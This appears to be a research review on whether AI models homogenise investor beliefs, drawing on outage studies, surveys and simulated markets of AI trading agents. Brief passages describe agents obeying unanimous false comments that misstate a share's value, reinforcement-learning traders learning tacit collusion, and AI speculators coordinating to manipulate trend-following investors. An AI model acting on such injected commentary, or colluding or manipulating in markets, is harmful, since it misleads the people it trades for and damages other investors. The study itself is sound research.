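By December 2026, the leading models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Most of the evidence comes from older ones.

| Study | Newest models tested | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Six models trained on data from before November 2023 | Agreement |
| Kim and colleagues | Models available by early 2025 | Shared error |
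| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Shared error, mixed with chance |
| Carlin and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast | Agreement |
| Hu and Zhao | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Adoption of analysts' opinions |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Shared error |
| Zhang | Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, up to November 2026 | Agreement, mostly |

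The best evidence that models read headlines differently is therefore the oldest. Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy suggests that repeating the work with current models would show less disagreement. But Cheng's models differed most in their predictions for the following week, when a share's price depends on how other investors react as well as on the news. Greater accuracy on test questions may not resolve that disagreement.

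## Does access to AI make investors' beliefs and trades more alike?

AI models often give similar answers, but those answers affect prices only if investors ask for them and act on them. Survey estimates of how many investors ask vary. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors, meaning people who invest their own money, and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. The online broker eToro reports much lower figures. In its 2025 global survey, 19 percent of investors used AI tools to pick or change their investments, up from 13 percent a year earlier (FX News Group, *eToro survey reveals retail investors increasingly adopt AI tools*). The British figure was 18 percent (DIY Investor, *Retail investors flock to AI tools*, 2025). The fund company Fidelity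 International put the British figure at 23 percent in June 2026 (Professional Paraplanner, *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions*, 2026).

Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, since far more people will use AI to look something up than will change their portfolio because of it. The surveys also define investors loosely. For its American survey, *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools*, eToro counted anyone who held at least one investment product, with or without an adviser, so someone with a single fund counts as much as someone who trades every day. The figures also don't show how much money AI influences. In Fidelity's survey, 36 percent of investors aged 18 to 34 used AI, compared with 5 percent of those over 55, who usually have more to invest.

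People who ask an AI may also ignore its advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment with pension portfolios, distinguishes whether people revise their choice, whether they move toward the recommendation, and how much of the way they go. If 40 percent of investors ask an AI and half of those move their estimates halfway toward its answer, the average estimate moves only a tenth of the way. In the earlier example of investors adopting an AI, that would cut the average estimate's typical error from 6.3 dollars to 5.8.

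### What happens when ChatGPT stops working

People who use AI differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups' trades can't isolate the effect of AI. Outages offer a better test because ChatGPT sometimes fails during the trading day for reasons unrelated to shares, such as a database fault or a power failure at a data center. Researchers can compare trading during an outage, when investors who rely on ChatGPT suddenly have to do without it, with trading at the same time on other days. Cheng, Hu and Li did this in their study of headlines. If investors' opinions differ more during outages, then ChatGPT normally makes them more alike.

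Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) used this method to test whether ChatGPT makes retail investors more alike. It covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours and lasted 101 minutes on average. For each stock, it compares each five-minute window of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. That gives almost 1.6 million windows for 2,340 stocks popular with retail investors.

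Retail investors traded 5.6 percent fewer shares during ChatGPT outages, so some of them evidently use it when they trade. Three measures of disagreement rose, and share prices moved together less. Within an industry, the strongest common influence explained 14.1 percent of the movement in share prices during outages, compared with 20.8 percent at other times. Prices were also less volatile, and the volatility common to all shares fell by the largest proportion.

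| Part of a share's volatility | Average level | Fall during outages | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the company | 0.72 | 0.087 | 12.1% |
| Shared with its industry | 0.18 | 0.037 | 20.6% |
| Shared with the whole market | 0.24 | 0.066 | 27.5% |

Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer". This extends the theory of shared error to errors shared across stocks as well as across investors. If one model leads to similar mistakes about many companies at once, those mistakes no longer cancel out.

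The study also suggests that ChatGPT reduces the buying that softens price falls. Retail investors tend to buy shares that have dropped overnight and sell those that have risen, and this tendency was more than five times as strong during ChatGPT outages. Trading was also cheaper during outages, since each trade moved the price 15 percent less than usual.

### How well the outage evidence holds up

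All three measures of disagreement in this study come from trading volume, since it did not observe what investors believed. Two of them subtract trading across the whole market from retail trading in a stock. Retail trading fell during outages, so these two measures could rise only if trading across the market fell by more.

Suppose that retail trading in a stock is normally 0.2 on some scale and market-wide trading is 1.36, so the difference is −1.16, the average in the data. If an outage cuts retail trading by 5.6 percent and market-wide trading by 9 percent, the difference rises to −1.05. That increase of 0.11 is about as large as the rise in measured disagreement that Xiaoxue He found, although nobody in the example has changed their mind. The third measure subtracts the trading that price changes would normally explain. Prices moved less during outages, so this measure could have risen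 for a similar reason.

A more direct test is whether retail investors trade in the same direction. If ChatGPT makes them do so, their order imbalance should be smaller when ChatGPT fails. Instead, the imbalance rose slightly during outages, by an amount that could easily be chance. It also varied more from one window to the next, which Xiaoxue He interprets as a loss of coordination. But that increase in variation was less than 2 percent, and part of it could come from having fewer trades, since small samples vary more.

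The evidence that shares move together less during outages is better, though the comparison is slightly uneven. Each outage is a single stretch of trading, while its comparison sample combines up to five days. Unrelated shares can seem to move together by chance in a short sample, so Xiaoxue He subtracts the amount expected by chance, which lowers the score more for the shorter sample. If 30 shares moved exactly together, they would score about 82 percent during an outage of 72 minutes (the median) and about 92 percent on the comparison days. The gap in the data is about a third, so the correction can explain only some of it.

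The 27.5 percent fall in market-wide volatility rests on only 21 outages. Including thousands of stocks doesn't add evidence, because the whole market has one level of volatility on any given day. With so few outages, a few unusual comparison days can change the estimate a lot. The outage of March 20, 2023 lasted all afternoon, and its comparison days were March 13, 14, 16 and 17, just after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Xiaoxue He repeated most of the tests after leaving out days with company news, days with major economic announcements and very short outages, but didn't report these checks for market-wide volatility. A 6 percent drop in retail trades also seems too small to reduce the whole market's volatility by more than a quarter, unless professionals paused too.

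The study's case that ChatGPT causes overreaction depends on what prices did after investors traded. In ordinary times, shares that retail investors were selling heavily fell further over the next 15 minutes and then recovered within a few days. This pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages, but none of the main comparisons between outages and ordinary times for selling is significant at the 5 percent level. One is significant when the test excludes selling that recent trades and price moves would predict. The clearest result in the main test is that shares retail investors bought heavily did worse over the next three days if they bought during an outage, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping buyers. Xiaoxue He reports no significant effect on the buying side, although the paper's results include this one. The buying result may be luck, since the test makes 14 comparisons.

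Xiaoxue He lists other limits. The data don't show what anyone asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it, and investors may have switched to another AI during an outage, which would make the measured effects too small. A 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, which LeCompte describes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, addresses switching by separating failures of one service from failures of several at once. It uses outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025.

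Outage studies can't show how beliefs change over months, because someone who asked ChatGPT about a company on Monday still has that opinion during an outage on Tuesday. Bubbles take years to form, so a method that removes AI for an hour or two could miss the convergence in beliefs that matters most. Another weakness is that 15 of the 21 outages happened in 2023, when fewer people used AI to invest and the models were much less capable.

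### Better information or a shared mistake?

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) had already studied outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* and seen many of the same changes in trading, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Some of the details below come from Chong's article *Generative AI and the stock market*.

| | Cheng, Lin and Zhao | Xiaoxue He |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | 8, from February to August 2023 | 21, in 2023 and 2024 |
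| Trading volume | About 10% lower | 5.6% lower among retail investors |
| Effect of a trade on the price | Smaller | 15% smaller |
| Volatility | Lower | 9% lower |
| Explanation | Less trading on good information | Less overreaction |

The first three findings fit either explanation. Dealers move the price more after each order when well-informed traders are in the market. If those traders depend on ChatGPT, each order moves the price less during an outage. The same happens if ChatGPT normally leads many people to trade in the same direction, because during an outage dealers no longer have to take on more and more unwanted shares.

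We can tell the two explanations apart by whether prices later prove more accurate. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. In the 2024 version of their paper, they measured how much a company's investors depended on AI by how far trading in its shares dropped during AI outages. This evidence is early, but at least as good as the evidence for overreaction.

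They also found that volume didn't drop until about 30 minutes into an outage, and that it dropped most for companies with news that day. This suggests investors were using ChatGPT to digest news and then deciding for themselves. The drop was larger among institutions than among retail investors, which could explain how an outage calms the whole market. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk, while other kinds of fund gained nothing. It also reports that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more efficient.

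Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, thinks retail investors will use AI models "blindly", while institutions know how to handle the models' biases, according to Axios' *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious* (2025). If Lo is right, evidence from outages that mostly interrupt professionals would make AI look more helpful than it is for everyone else.

Both explanations could be right at different levels of use. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI adds information to the market but also makes investors' errors more alike, so prices become more accurate as adoption begins and less accurate as it spreads further. The adoption example showed the same pattern, with the average estimate most accurate when 29 percent of investors followed the AI. The paper also finds that prices take in information more slowly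 during outages. If adoption in 2023 was still below the level where accuracy peaks, good results from that year don't show what happens when most investors use AI.

Studies that don't rely on outages also have mixed results. Stanco and Chung compared American stocks before and after ChatGPT's launch, from November 2021 to November 2023. According to CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?*, they found that the stocks of companies with a lot of available information became less volatile and easier to trade, the opposite of what Xiaoxue He would predict. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an outage study, though, because interest rates and much else changed over those two years.

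### Do investors trade on the AI's reading?

Outage studies can't show whether investors traded in the direction ChatGPT suggested, but Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou came closer to testing this. They had ChatGPT judge the tone of 19 years of earnings calls (managers' discussions of results with analysts) and compared its judgments with trades by retail investors and short sellers, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025). Li and Yu report that as ChatGPT spread, retail investors' trades matched its readings more closely, which narrowed their disadvantage against short sellers.

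This is some of the best evidence that AI makes investors' trades more alike. But that convergence doesn't harm prices when ChatGPT has interpreted the call correctly.

Investors who ask the same AI don't all get the same reading, either. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses data on the questions investors put to an AI platform and the answers they received. Who was asking explained most of the variation in the answers. According to a summary from HEC Paris, investors tended to start with broad questions and learn to ask for more specific interpretations, and some got much more out of the AI than others. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that a shared AI gives everyone the same opinion. It does agree with both outage studies on some points. More AI use went with better-informed trading, as Cheng, Lin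 and Zhao would expect, and with shares that were harder to trade cheaply, as Xiaoxue He found.

Some of the variety in answers may come from people looking for confirmation. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) found that users can get a chatbot to support what they already want to believe, even when the chatbot isn't biased. That keeps opinions different, but it doesn't make them independent. If most users start out hoping that the same popular stock will rise, the chatbot will confirm the same error for all of them.

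### When everyone buys the same index fund

AI can also make portfolios more alike by steering people away from picking stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following GPT-5.2's advice would move people toward diversified funds. According to Stanford GSB, the models often named Vanguard or Fidelity index funds, which hold every share in a market index, even when people hadn't asked for a particular product. The AI portfolios in Carlin's study were instead full of semiconductor companies, but the researchers there had asked for stocks. People who ask how to invest their savings apparently get more cautious advice than people who ask which shares to buy.

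Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT suggests that AI also affects which investments people hold. According to Xiaoxue He's summary, Even-Tov and colleagues found that the ban made the investments within each portfolio more likely to rise and fall together and the portfolios more volatile, without improving returns. Investors seem to have diversified less well without ChatGPT.

Someone who buys an index fund stops expressing an opinion about any single company. Their portfolio looks like millions of others, but this does little harm to the relative prices of shares. In the earlier case of 10,000 investors with an error correlation of 0.1, the average estimate was typically off by 6.33 dollars. If nine in ten of them moved to index funds, the average of the remaining thousand would typically be off by 6.35 dollars. The average could become more accurate if the people who left were the worst judges,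 but it would become less accurate if they were the ones who thought differently from the rest.

Index investors still have to decide how much of their savings to put into stocks, and a shared mistake about that could move the whole market. AI advice to keep a fixed half of their savings in stocks would steady the market, while advice to sell after a fall would destabilize it. GPT-5.2's recommendations would mostly help in a crash, because they include larger cash savings, which make people less likely to have to sell stocks to pay bills. They also call for a smaller proportion of savings in stocks as people age, so investors of different ages wouldn't all hold the same proportion.

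Index funds may partly explain why shares move together less during ChatGPT outages. If ChatGPT nudges people toward index funds, each purchase buys every company in the index at once, so shares will move together more even if nobody has misread the news. The outage data leave out trades in the funds themselves, but large purchases of a fund can raise the prices of the shares it holds. Nobody has measured how much of the effect comes from index-fund buying.

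### AI in investors' discussions and analysts' reports

Investors also come across AI-written opinions without asking for them. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) used detection software to estimate which posts about American companies from June 2022 to December 2024 were AI-generated. They studied Seeking Alpha, which pays contributors for investment articles that editors review before publication, and Reddit's r/WallStreetBets, where anyone can post without review. On Seeking Alpha, the average estimated probability that an article was AI-generated rose from almost nothing to 13.7 percent by late 2023, then fell after the site discouraged AI-written articles. On WallStreetBets, the average for posts reached 7.1 percent by the end of 2024.

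| After an AI-generated post | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion in the comments | 10% narrower over ten days | No significant change |
| Tone of later comments | Doesn't follow the post's | Follows the post's |
| Share price | Moves in the direction the article suggested, with no reversal | More volatile, with more sudden jumps |

On Seeking Alpha, AI articles seem to have brought opinions together by supplying useful information. A very positive AI article predicted a return about 0.35 percentage points higher over the following week, while articles written without AI did not predict returns. On WallStreetBets, commenters took on the mood of the post. In the five days after an AI post, the chance that a stock would reach its highest price in 21 days rose by 18 percent, and the chance of an extreme jump by 44 percent.

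These findings are associations, and people choose when to use AI. Seeking Alpha's contributors used it more for companies they hadn't covered recently, whereas AI posts on WallStreetBets were 44 to 55 percent more common after heavy buying by retail investors. Heavy buying often leads to wild prices even without AI, so the AI posts may have accompanied the excitement instead of causing it. If AI did make the posts more persuasive, the investors who followed them were copying one another as investors did before AI, and a rising price can discourage such copying.

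Professional analysts' opinions have also moved toward those of AI models. Li and Yu found that AI models attach more importance to companies' environmental and social records than fund managers do. They looked for the same leaning in more than 36,000 reports by analysts at leading brokerages in 2023 and 2024, using software to detect AI-written text. After analysts started using AI, they wrote more about these issues and became more likely to recommend companies with high scores on them. Compared with other analysts, they also became more optimistic about those companies and slightly less optimistic about companies with low scores. General enthusiasm for shares can't explain why they became more optimistic about only one group.

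The analysts who adopted AI early may have been warming to such companies anyway, and their recommendations may turn out to be right. While only some analysts used AI, their reports would also have increased disagreement among analysts as a group, even as the AI users' opinions were converging.

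## What happens in simulated markets where AI agents trade?

Because researchers can't rerun a year of stock trading without ChatGPT, they can instead build small markets, decide what the shares are worth, and fill each market with AI agents (language models that place trades themselves). In these markets, the agents rarely copy one another, and some price shares almost perfectly. Others inflate bubbles even when their instructions include the exact value of a share.

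### AI agents rarely copy one another

Hansen and Lee put four language models through the herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run on finance professionals. Each agent's private hint was right 70 percent of the time. In the version where copying others is never profitable, the models followed their hints in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. In the version where copying can be profitable, the models followed their hints in 97 percent of decisions and the professionals in 51 percent.

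The models sometimes made the same trade whatever their hint, in 9 percent of decisions in the first version and none in the second. These trades always went against the crowd, apparently by mistake. In one market, the price had fallen to 15.52 after heavy selling, but two agents still planned to buy even with a bad hint. They valued the share at 30, because a bad hint by itself means a 30 percent chance of 100. Taking the earlier sales into account, it was worth about 7. Nearly two thirds of the models' explanations valued the share from the hint alone. So agents can make the same mistake at the same moment without copying anyone.

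The models also earned less because they were reluctant to copy. In the second version, copying was the better choice in 37 percent of decisions, but the models never did it. Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt to tell the models when copying would earn them more. The models copied in 47 percent of decisions, compared with the 82 percent in which copying was the better choice, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

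This is a much stronger push than telling an agent to make money. When Hansen and Lee described the agent as a professional trader who maximizes profits, it behaved much as before. A bank could train its models for profit, but it couldn't tell them when copying would be profitable, because nobody knows that in advance in a real market.

Other changes made little difference. The models behaved the same whether the experiment's currency was worthless or worth a million pounds a unit, and they still didn't herd when Hansen and Lee lengthened each round from 8 trades to 20. But when red stood for a good hint and green for a bad one, the models traded against their hints in a quarter of all decisions, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have this problem. The color test is a small example of how a common interpreter could fail, since everyone who relied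 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have made the same wrong trade at once.

Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI could lead to fewer bubbles. Their experiment supports this only for bubbles caused by copying, which are probably a minor kind because price changes already discourage copying. Each agent in the experiment also received an independent hint, whereas investors who ask the same model about the same news do not. Hansen and Lee leave that problem to other researchers.

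### More capable models react more alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked directly for similar reactions among AI models. They gave seven models 64 invented trading situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the gap and subtracted that part. For example, if a model normally buys one share for every dollar by which the price is too low, but buys 26 shares when the price is 20 dollars too low, the other 6 must come from its reaction to something else.

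They then measured the correlation between the leftovers for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher when the two models were more capable. Capability and whether the models came from the same company together explained about half of the differences between pairs, but coming from the same company had no detectable effect of its own. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors on multiple-choice questions.

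Ross and colleagues also calculated what would happen if many models traded together. The variance of the leftover fell from 0.021 for one model to no less than 0.010 for any number of models, because averaging doesn't cancel the part they share. The typical leftover therefore shrinks by at most about 30 percent.

These leftovers aren't necessarily errors. A model that sensibly buys less of a volatile share will have one, and two good models will have similar ones. Capable models may also answer more consistently, and a weak model whose answers are partly random won't correlate well with anything, even if it has the same underlying opinions as the others. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

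### Good information, then false information

Ross and colleagues also built a market to test how similar reactions affect prices. It ran for 100 rounds, and the share's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some of the traders were copies of one model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the share's value as AI agents made up more of the market. When only AI agents traded, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but had the largest gap, because it placed the smallest orders for a given mispricing.

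The AI agents, unsurprisingly, did better than random traders. Every round, each agent received a slightly noisy estimate of the share's true value, and it only had to buy below that estimate and sell above it. Investors in real markets have no such estimate.

In the next experiment, all the agents also read eight comments each round. When the comments mixed good and bad news, every order pushed the price toward value, and the agents still kept the price close to it. In the other version, all eight comments falsely said that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. With these comments, the price became less accurate as the AI agents' share of the market grew. When only AI agents traded, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price toward value fell to 68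 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

The size of the error follows largely from the instructions. An agent that follows the comments will value a 100-dollar share at between 70 and 80 dollars. Different models, or people, would make the same mistake if they obeyed. The experiment shows that these models often believe commentary that is unanimous and wrong. It doesn't show that using the same model made things worse, because every agent in a market had both the same model and the same comments. To separate the two causes, Ross and colleagues would have needed markets where different models read the same comments and markets where copies of one model read different comments. They ran neither, and they repeated each version of the experiment only three times.

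The appendix covers markets with a mix of models, but only in theory. It splits each agent's error into a part shared by copies of the same model, a part shared by all agents because they are in the same situation, and a part unique to that agent. Suppose each agent is typically off by 20 dollars, and these parts make up 40, 30 and 30 percent of the variance. In a very large market, the average is then typically off by 16.7 dollars if everyone uses one model, 13.2 dollars if investors divide equally among three, and never less than about 11 dollars however many models they use. False news that everyone reads enlarges the second part, so using more models helps less.

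The appendix assumes that the parts belonging to different models are unrelated, but in the first experiment, capable models from different companies reacted alike. If models do react alike, switching between them would help less than this example suggests. On the other hand, Ross and colleagues say that the main thing all agents in their simulation shared was their starting portfolio, which made them run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real investors start with very different portfolios.

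### AI agents that chase rising prices

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) reports experiments in which many AI agents overpaid for a share even though nobody gave them false news. The design resembles the laboratory markets in which Smith and colleagues first produced bubbles. Each period, a share pays 0.7 units of cash on average and cash earns 5 percent. After 20 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14 units. The share is therefore worth 14 throughout, and the agents are told this in their instructions. Averaged over 14 models, the price still rose well above 14 and then fell back.

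The average hides very large differences between models. The table shows how far the price typically was from 14 when 20 copies of one model traded with one another, and when that model shared the market with a different one.

| Model | Only this model | Mixed with another model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
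| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |

Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 come from the same company and are the same size, yet one produced enormous bubbles and the other almost none. Markets that mixed models mostly priced the share more accurately than markets of bubble-prone models alone, but less accurately than markets of models that priced it correctly. This is consistent with the averaging argument when the models' errors are in the same direction, because an accurate model can reduce a shared error but not cancel it.

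The agents' forecasts help explain the bubbles. When the price had just risen by 10 percent, agents expected the return over the next ten periods to be 4 to 6 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have. Investors in surveys make the same mistake, but the agents acted on their forecasts much more consistently than people usually do. Ouyang and Sui suggest that this is partly because a model writes its forecast just before its order, so the forecast influences the order. AI agents that share a wrong expectation might therefore move prices more than people who share it.

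Agents also wrote notes about their plans. When the price was above 14, the notes more often described buying an overpriced share to resell it later, which is how Harrison and Kreps explained prices above everyone's valuation. The notes are weaker evidence than the trades because another language model graded them.

Extra instructions changed the size of the bubbles. The price averaged about 17 without them, 22 when Ouyang and Sui encouraged every agent to chase trends, and 15 when they told agents to pay less attention to trends and more to the share's value. Encouraging agents to follow the crowd had almost no effect, which fits Hansen and Lee's finding that models are reluctant to copy. So a firm whose trading software gives many customers the same instructions could affect prices even if those customers chose different models.

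### When the best forecast is wrong about value

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where agents forecast the price instead of trading. Six agents take part, and a formula turns their forecasts into a price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. If everyone expects a price of 60, the price is 60, which is also the share's fundamental value. If everyone expects 100, the price is about 98. The price therefore ends up close to whatever the agents expect, and agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price. The instructions don't state the fundamental value, but an agent can calculate it by dividing 3 by 0.05.

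In markets of six copies of the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven produced no bubbles, but their forecasts were mostly biased. In the original experiment with people, five of six groups produced a bubble.

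Saxena and colleagues think bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can project a trend but don't work out what the share is worth. In support of this, Qwen3-14B produced bubbles when it reasoned step by step and none when they turned this off. But o3, which they consider near the frontier, produced a bubble in all six runs, so ability alone can't explain the results.

Six copies of Gemini 3 Flash all forecast exactly 60 in every period, so there was no disagreement and the price matched the asset's fundamental value. The model's training data may have helped. It sometimes mentioned the price formula, which nobody had given it, and it recognized the original 2008 experiment when asked, though it couldn't give the height of the bubbles.

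Mixing models made the market less predictable. Saxena and colleagues combined six models. On their own, two produced bubbles, two kept the price near 60, and two did neither. Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, although the same six models traded every time. In six of those runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and the turbulence came later.

Saxena and colleagues put one agent at a time into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which produces bubbles. The sound models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both started by forecasting 60 but switched to following the trend to earn more, so they didn't hold the price down.

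| Sixth agent | Its average earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwen agents | Periods for the bubble to reach its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 |

With a sixth copy of Qwen, the bubble took 6.6 periods to peak. GPT-5 Mini, a cautious trend follower, slowed it down. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts, earned the most, and made the bubble sharper. It behaved like Keynes's investor who guesses how the crowd will behave, and like the hedge funds that rode the dot-com boom. An investor who knows what a share is worth may have little reason to correct its price if predicting what others will pay is more profitable.

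Agents in this market only made forecasts, so they couldn't bet against the price. Ouyang and Sui's agents couldn't sell short or borrow either. Both designs therefore leave out the traders most likely to shrink a bubble, and probably produce larger bubbles than would form where short selling is easy.

### Wording can decide which models trade

A market can contain several models and still get most of its orders from one of them. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) built markets of 15 agents, five running a small version of Mistral, five Qwen and five Llama. Agents could buy, sell or do nothing after reading a piece of company news. In one case, a company announced that it would lay off 20 percent of its staff. Agents in half of the markets read only the facts. The others read a longer version that explained the consequences and described how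 some traders had reacted.

| Model | Share of agents | Agents that traded, factual version | Agents that traded, longer version | Share of orders, factual version | Share of orders, longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 33% | 14% | 75% | 18% | 57% |
| Qwen | 33% | 48% | 40% | 60% | 31% |
| Llama | 33% | 18% | 15% | 23% | 12% |

Mistral agents placed only buy orders in both versions, but the longer text led many more of them to trade. Over 30 markets, all the agents together went from placing 54 more sell orders than buy orders to placing 55 more buy orders than sell orders. Someone who knew only that each model ran a third of the agents would not have expected either result.

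Some of the Mistral agents that stayed out gave pessimistic reasons. Because they placed no orders, their opinions didn't affect the price, much like those of the pessimists in Miller's theory who own no shares to sell. Mistral's orders therefore looked unanimous even though its agents disagreed.

The longer text contained new claims and reports of other people's trades, so it differed in more than tone. Li and Bandyopadhyay therefore ran a larger experiment on six new events, following a plan they fixed in advance. They wrote two versions of each story with the same three factual sentences. One version also had a sentence calling one fact favorable and another calling a different fact unfavorable. They ran 1,500 matched pairs of markets for each event, then repeated the whole experiment with separately written texts.

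The two extra sentences moved an average of 21 percent of orders from one model to another in the first set of texts and 14 percent in the second. They also made agents trade less and almost eliminated net buying in the first set. But the same models gained in both sets for only three of the six events. So wording reliably changes which models trade, but it's hard to predict which ones will gain. Li and Bandyopadhyay didn't test whether longer text alone would have had the same effect.

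Regulators worry that many firms will rely on a few AI providers, and counting providers is an obvious way to check. In the first two news stories, estimates based on that count would have differed from the actual mix of orders by 18 to 45 percentage points. Order imbalance, another common measure, can also stay nearly the same when the mix changes. When a company announced that it was issuing new shares, changing the wording raised Qwen's share of orders by 48 points, but sell orders outnumbered buy orders by 29 in one version and 26 in the other. Qwen sold much more, Mistral bought more, and Llama sold less, so the changes nearly canceled out.

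Li and Bandyopadhyay never set a fundamental value, so their experiments can't show whether prices became more or less accurate. Wording that draws in one model improves the price if that model is right about the news. Their models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger models might respond less to changes in wording.

### Coordination without an agreement

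AI agents can also learn to act alike because it is profitable, without sharing an opinion. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that had some information about a share's value and traded by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and repeating the profitable ones. These programs are much simpler than language models. Without being programmed to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

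Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen, one of which relies on punishment. If a speculator trades too heavily, the others can tell from the price and respond by trading heavily too, which destroys everyone's profit for a while. This requires a market with little random trading, because otherwise the speculators can't detect the heavy trading from the price.

The other comes from a shared flaw in how the programs learn. If a program loses money on a few large trades through bad luck, it stops making them and never finds out that they would have been profitable on average. It keeps making small trades because they lose less when luck is bad. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious, and this can happen even when none of them reacts to the others.

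Either way, the price reflects less of what the speculators know, and trading becomes more expensive for everyone else. At first, the price responds too little to news, which is different from a bubble. But Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer work by Dou and Goldstein on how better-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise. Gemini 3 Flash did something similar by itself when it profited from five trend followers while sharpening their bubble.

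In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial writer Aaron Brown objects to calling this collusion, asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" His point about the word is fair and would matter in court, but it doesn't change the effect on prices.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, argues that simulated traders with no intelligence can produce a fairly efficient market only because their mistakes are independent. It adds that programs trained on similar data or running on the same model may make the same mistakes, and then the market's rules can't be relied on to correct them.

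### Why the results differ

| Study | What agents knew about the share's value | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | A private hint, right 70% of the time | Traded one at a time | Little copying |
| Ross and colleagues | A noisy estimate every round | Traded alongside random traders | Accurate prices, unless the comments were false |
| Ouyang and Sui | The exact value | Traded with one another and forecast prices | Large bubbles with some models, none with others |
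| Saxena and colleagues | Enough to calculate it | Only forecast prices | Large bubbles with some models, none with others |
| Li and Bandyopadhyay | Only the news | Chose whether to trade | Wording changed which models traded |

Telling agents the true value isn't enough to stop a bubble. Ouyang and Sui did so and still got some very large ones. The agents' task seems to matter more. Prices strayed about 50 percent from the true value when Gemini 2.0 Flash traded in Ouyang and Sui's market. With the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Ross's market came within 1.33 dollars of a value of about 100. The difference between the two models is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In Ross's market, an agent could do well by comparing two numbers and trading on the difference. In Ouyang and Sui's, it also had to forecast prices up to ten periods ahead and earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave it a reason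 to think about where the price was going rather than what the share was worth.

The results also depend on the model's version, as the two Llamas show, and on its instructions, so it is risky to generalize from any one of these experiments to "AI" as a whole. None of them tested the strongest models available in December 2026. The newest they tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3 Flash.

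Simulations are good at showing cause and effect. Li and Bandyopadhyay could change two sentences, keep everything else the same and run thousands of markets, which no study of ChatGPT outages can do. Simulations can also disprove general claims. Six copies of one model priced a share perfectly and six different models often didn't, so a variety of models doesn't always make prices more accurate.

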